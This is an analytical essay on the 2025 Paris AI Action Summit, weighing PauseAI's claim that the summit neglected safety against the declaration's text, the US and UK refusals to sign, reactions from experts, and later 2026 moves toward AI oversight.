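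The declaration does not mention the loss of human control over AI, the use of AI to make weapons, the testing of frontier models, or the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review that governments had commissioned through the earlier summits. It also leaves out military AI, but France did not introduce that exclusion. According to a note in Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the declaration covered only civil uses, as previous summits had.

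The organisers had said that safety remained on the agenda under the heading of trust. The declaration gives this defence little support, since most of its paragraph on trust and safety is about what other summits had achieved.

The declaration also imposes no legal duties and sets no deadlines for future safety work. Its signatories use verbs such as "recognize", "underline" and "look forward". A non-binding declaration can still be useful, as Pause IA's own example of the human cloning declaration suggests, but that declaration called on governments to prohibit a particular practice, and the Paris text contains no call to prohibit anything.

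### Who signed, and who refused

The Canadian copy lists 60 signatories: 58 states (counting the Vatican), the European Union and the African Union Commission. China, India, Japan and most of the European Union's members signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

The British government said it had not signed the declaration because it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions of national security, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. A spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer also said that signing was not in the country's interest. In their RUSI commentary, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet thought the refusal could show a willingness to defend the legacy of Bletchley Park. That is a generous interpretation, though PauseAI too had wanted the summit to do more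 about global governance.

The American objections were of the opposite kind. Vance criticised excessive regulation of AI during the summit week. In *The Paris Summit*, a commentary for the European Policy Centre in Brussels, Torchio (2025) reported that the American delegation objected to references to existential risk, to environmental impact and to a role for the United Nations. The first objection is puzzling because neither the leaked draft nor the final text mentions existential risk. American officials may have been referring to another version or to the wider discussion in Paris. The other two objections fit the text well. Transformer had already predicted that the Trump administration might refuse to sign because of the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability.

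The American refusal to sign is a serious problem for the treaty that Fournes proposed at the Bastille. A government that would not sign a vague statement without obligations was very unlikely to accept a binding halt. Washington could conceivably take more interest in a hard bargain with China about security than in a statement about sustainable development, but nothing in Paris suggested that such a bargain was coming.

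By June 2026, Fournes had a general explanation for such failures. He and da Rui argued that politicians who accept the case for AI safety still do nothing, because no organised group of voters rewards them for acting. They cited Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, who told them she agreed with them but needed more public support. This may explain why sympathetic politicians are cautious, but it explains less about Vance, who opposed heavy regulation on principle, or the French hosts, who had a reason to court investors.

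### PauseAI's three requests

PauseAI had asked governments to work on treaties and regulations, to plan bodies that could enforce them, and to share good practice.

The summit delivered nothing new on treaties. The signatories wrote of "the need for a global reflection" on AI governance and reaffirmed their commitment to start a Global Dialogue on the subject and an independent scientific panel. Both came from the Global Digital Compact, which the United Nations General Assembly had already adopted. A scientific panel could eventually help prepare a treaty, as climate scientists have done, but the declaration does not give it that task.

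None of the new bodies announced at the summit can inspect an AI laboratory or stop it from training a dangerous model. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI", to support projects in areas such as data, computing power and training. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and planned a network of observatories on jobs. These bodies may produce useful information, and Nick Moës, who directs the think tank The Future Society, called the energy observatory an "important step forward".

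Governments did better at sharing practice, though mostly on subjects other than safety. They discussed AI and energy for the first time at one of these summits, and agreed to pool knowledge about AI's effects on work. The French foreign ministry also listed among the results a map of the organisations and needs involved in global AI governance. Exchanges about safety took place mainly at side events, which, according to Campos and Touzet, showed a year's progress in research on managing AI risks. PauseAI had asked how each nation could help in "protecting the world that we share", a request so loose that almost any serious exchange would partly satisfy it.

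The movement's forecast was correct, but it was a safe one, because neither Bletchley Park nor Seoul had produced a treaty or an enforcement agency. PauseAI had been dissatisfied with those summits too, and said of Seoul that companies had ignored their earlier voluntary commitments. The lack of a treaty or agency therefore doesn't show that Paris was worse than the earlier summits.

### The unfinished business from Seoul

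A comparison with earlier promises by governments and companies is more damaging to the organisers. In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and 27 countries signed a statement. Torchio adds that ten countries and the European Union pledged to set up and link AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and advise governments.

Two of the Seoul promises were due by the Paris summit. Companies were to publish their safety frameworks. Governments had agreed to identify risk thresholds, the points at which a frontier model would pose a severe danger without precautions, and stated an "ambition" to develop proposals for them. Transformer pointed out that the declaration doesn't mention these thresholds and gives no timeline for returning to them.

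RUSI had noted the lack of any follow-up from the companies, but that does not mean they failed to publish their frameworks. Voluntary promises work largely because someone will ask about them in public, and the Paris summit was the agreed occasion for asking. Without a treaty, a pause or even American agreement to a joint statement, governments could still have compared the frameworks, pointed out weak ones and named any company that had not produced one.

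The organisers treated the *International AI Safety Report* similarly. About a hundred scientists worked on it, and Transformer complained that the organisers pushed it into a side event while company executives took the main stage.

A crowded timetable is unlikely to explain all of this. Bouverot had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer, and Campos and Touzet saw banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The complaint that the summit neglected safety therefore seems well founded, at least for the dangers of the most advanced models.

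### Success or failure?

Supporters of the summit judged it by other measures. The French foreign ministry counted 28 heads of state and government, 468 business leaders, 500 representatives of civil society and about 60 "deliverables". In the Assemblée nationale, a speaker in the foreign affairs committee welcomed the fact that some sixty countries had signed a text calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI. The speaker also said that the AI race had begun and asked how the government would help French and European companies take a leading role in it.

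French organisations also used the summit as an occasion to launch projects. Hub France IA's *Retour sur l'AI Action Summit 2025* (2025), a newsletter from an association for the French AI sector, announced a national survey on AI in health care to coincide with the event. The announcement is evidence of enthusiasm for the summit more than of a considered judgement about it.

These achievements were real, and the promised investment was large. But they do not show that PauseAI was wrong, because a summit can attract many leaders and a lot of money and still neglect safety. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) described an event that mostly celebrated the benefits of AI, and quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the biggest risk could be "missing out". The French government and PauseAI largely agreed about what had happened,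 but the government considered this change of mood an accomplishment and PauseAI considered it a danger.

Many specialists shared PauseAI's concern. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, called the failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK's AI Safety Institute, said the leaked draft contained only platitudes and nothing concrete about technical research or government testing. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a second RUSI commentary, described a turn to "boosterism".

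Others had mixed feelings. Torchio found Macron's broader ambitions "commendable" and welcomed the investment, but noted that the declaration contained no substantial commitments on safety. Müller and Spielkamp wrote *AI Action Summit in Paris* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the social effects of automated systems. They asked whether the summit had been a missed opportunity, but were pleased that the sustainability of AI had become an international political issue.

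### Neglecting safety and needing a pause are different claims

Few of these critics concluded that governments should halt the training of powerful models. Bradley's complaint suggests that he wanted governments to do more research and testing, which presupposes new models to test. Amodei leads a company that trains such models. Transformer came closer to PauseAI by calling for meaningful international agreements instead of non-binding declarations, but it did not say that they should stop development.

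Campos and Touzet proposed splitting future summits into two tracks, one for governing frontier AI and another for using AI in the public interest. If that failed, they suggested a new forum modelled on the 1955 Geneva nuclear conference, where experts from rival governments met to discuss civilian technology and ended up discussing safety too. They also hoped Britain and the European Union would work together on AI risk. Torchio wanted Europe to keep taking part in the summits, enforce its digital laws and use the new interest in growth to its advantage.

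Pause IA can fairly cite all of these people as witnesses that the summit neglected safety, but not as supporters of a pause. Supporting a pause also requires believing that the danger is near, that testing and safety frameworks will not contain it, and that countries could enforce a halt. The summit provided little evidence on the first two points, and the American refusal weakened the case for the third.

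More people may sympathize with a pause than openly support one. In a 2026 comment, Fournes wrote that people like Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the safety report, deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle-ground position. That is plausible, but it is Fournes's interpretation, and a scientist might instead keep a distance because they disagree that a pause is the right remedy. Bengio did share one of Fournes's concerns in Paris, where he told the summit that cooperation between the United States and China was vital.

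### What has happened since

India hosted the next summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit kept the broad format, with "Safe and Trusted AI" as one of seven themes, so the series did not return to Bletchley Park's narrow focus.

In June 2026, Anthropic, which is itself taking part in the AI race, called for a way to coordinate a slowdown or pause in AI development. This differs from what Pause IA wants, because companies and governments could keep training larger models while they built such a system. Da Rui and Fournes want a binding treaty that stops this training, and a permanent body to enforce it. Fournes has listed "the capacity to pause" among the useful policies that a strong movement could support, alongside an international AI agency, but he regards the pause itself as the safest policy. There is no evidence that the campaign in Paris influenced Anthropic.

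Governments also began to return to subjects the Paris declaration had left out. On 21 September 2026, the leaders of more than twenty countries called for the most advanced AI to remain under human control. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*, they wanted safety tests before companies release models, independent evaluations, and a study of a possible international oversight mechanism. Germany and Spain signed, but the initial list did not include France, the United States, China or the United Kingdom. Four days later, Macron argued for an international organisation on AI, according to Noovo Info's *IA* (2026). His proposal is much closer to PauseAI's second request than anything in the 2025 declaration, although the organisation's strength would depend on the powers governments gave it.

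On 9 November 2026, after a meeting on AI, the French presidency published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*. It commits policymakers, researchers and developers to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The participants also agreed that progress on incident reporting and verification was urgent. They cited as groundwork the commitments companies had made in Seoul, which France had left off the programme of its own summit in February 2025.

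This change supports the complaint that the 2025 summit neglected important questions. Wildeford predicted at the time, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, that the mood would shift again. Pause IA did not necessarily cause the shift, as AI had also become much more capable in the meantime. France had not adopted the group's remedy either. The participants in the Paris Call still want to build advanced AI and make it "widely available to all".
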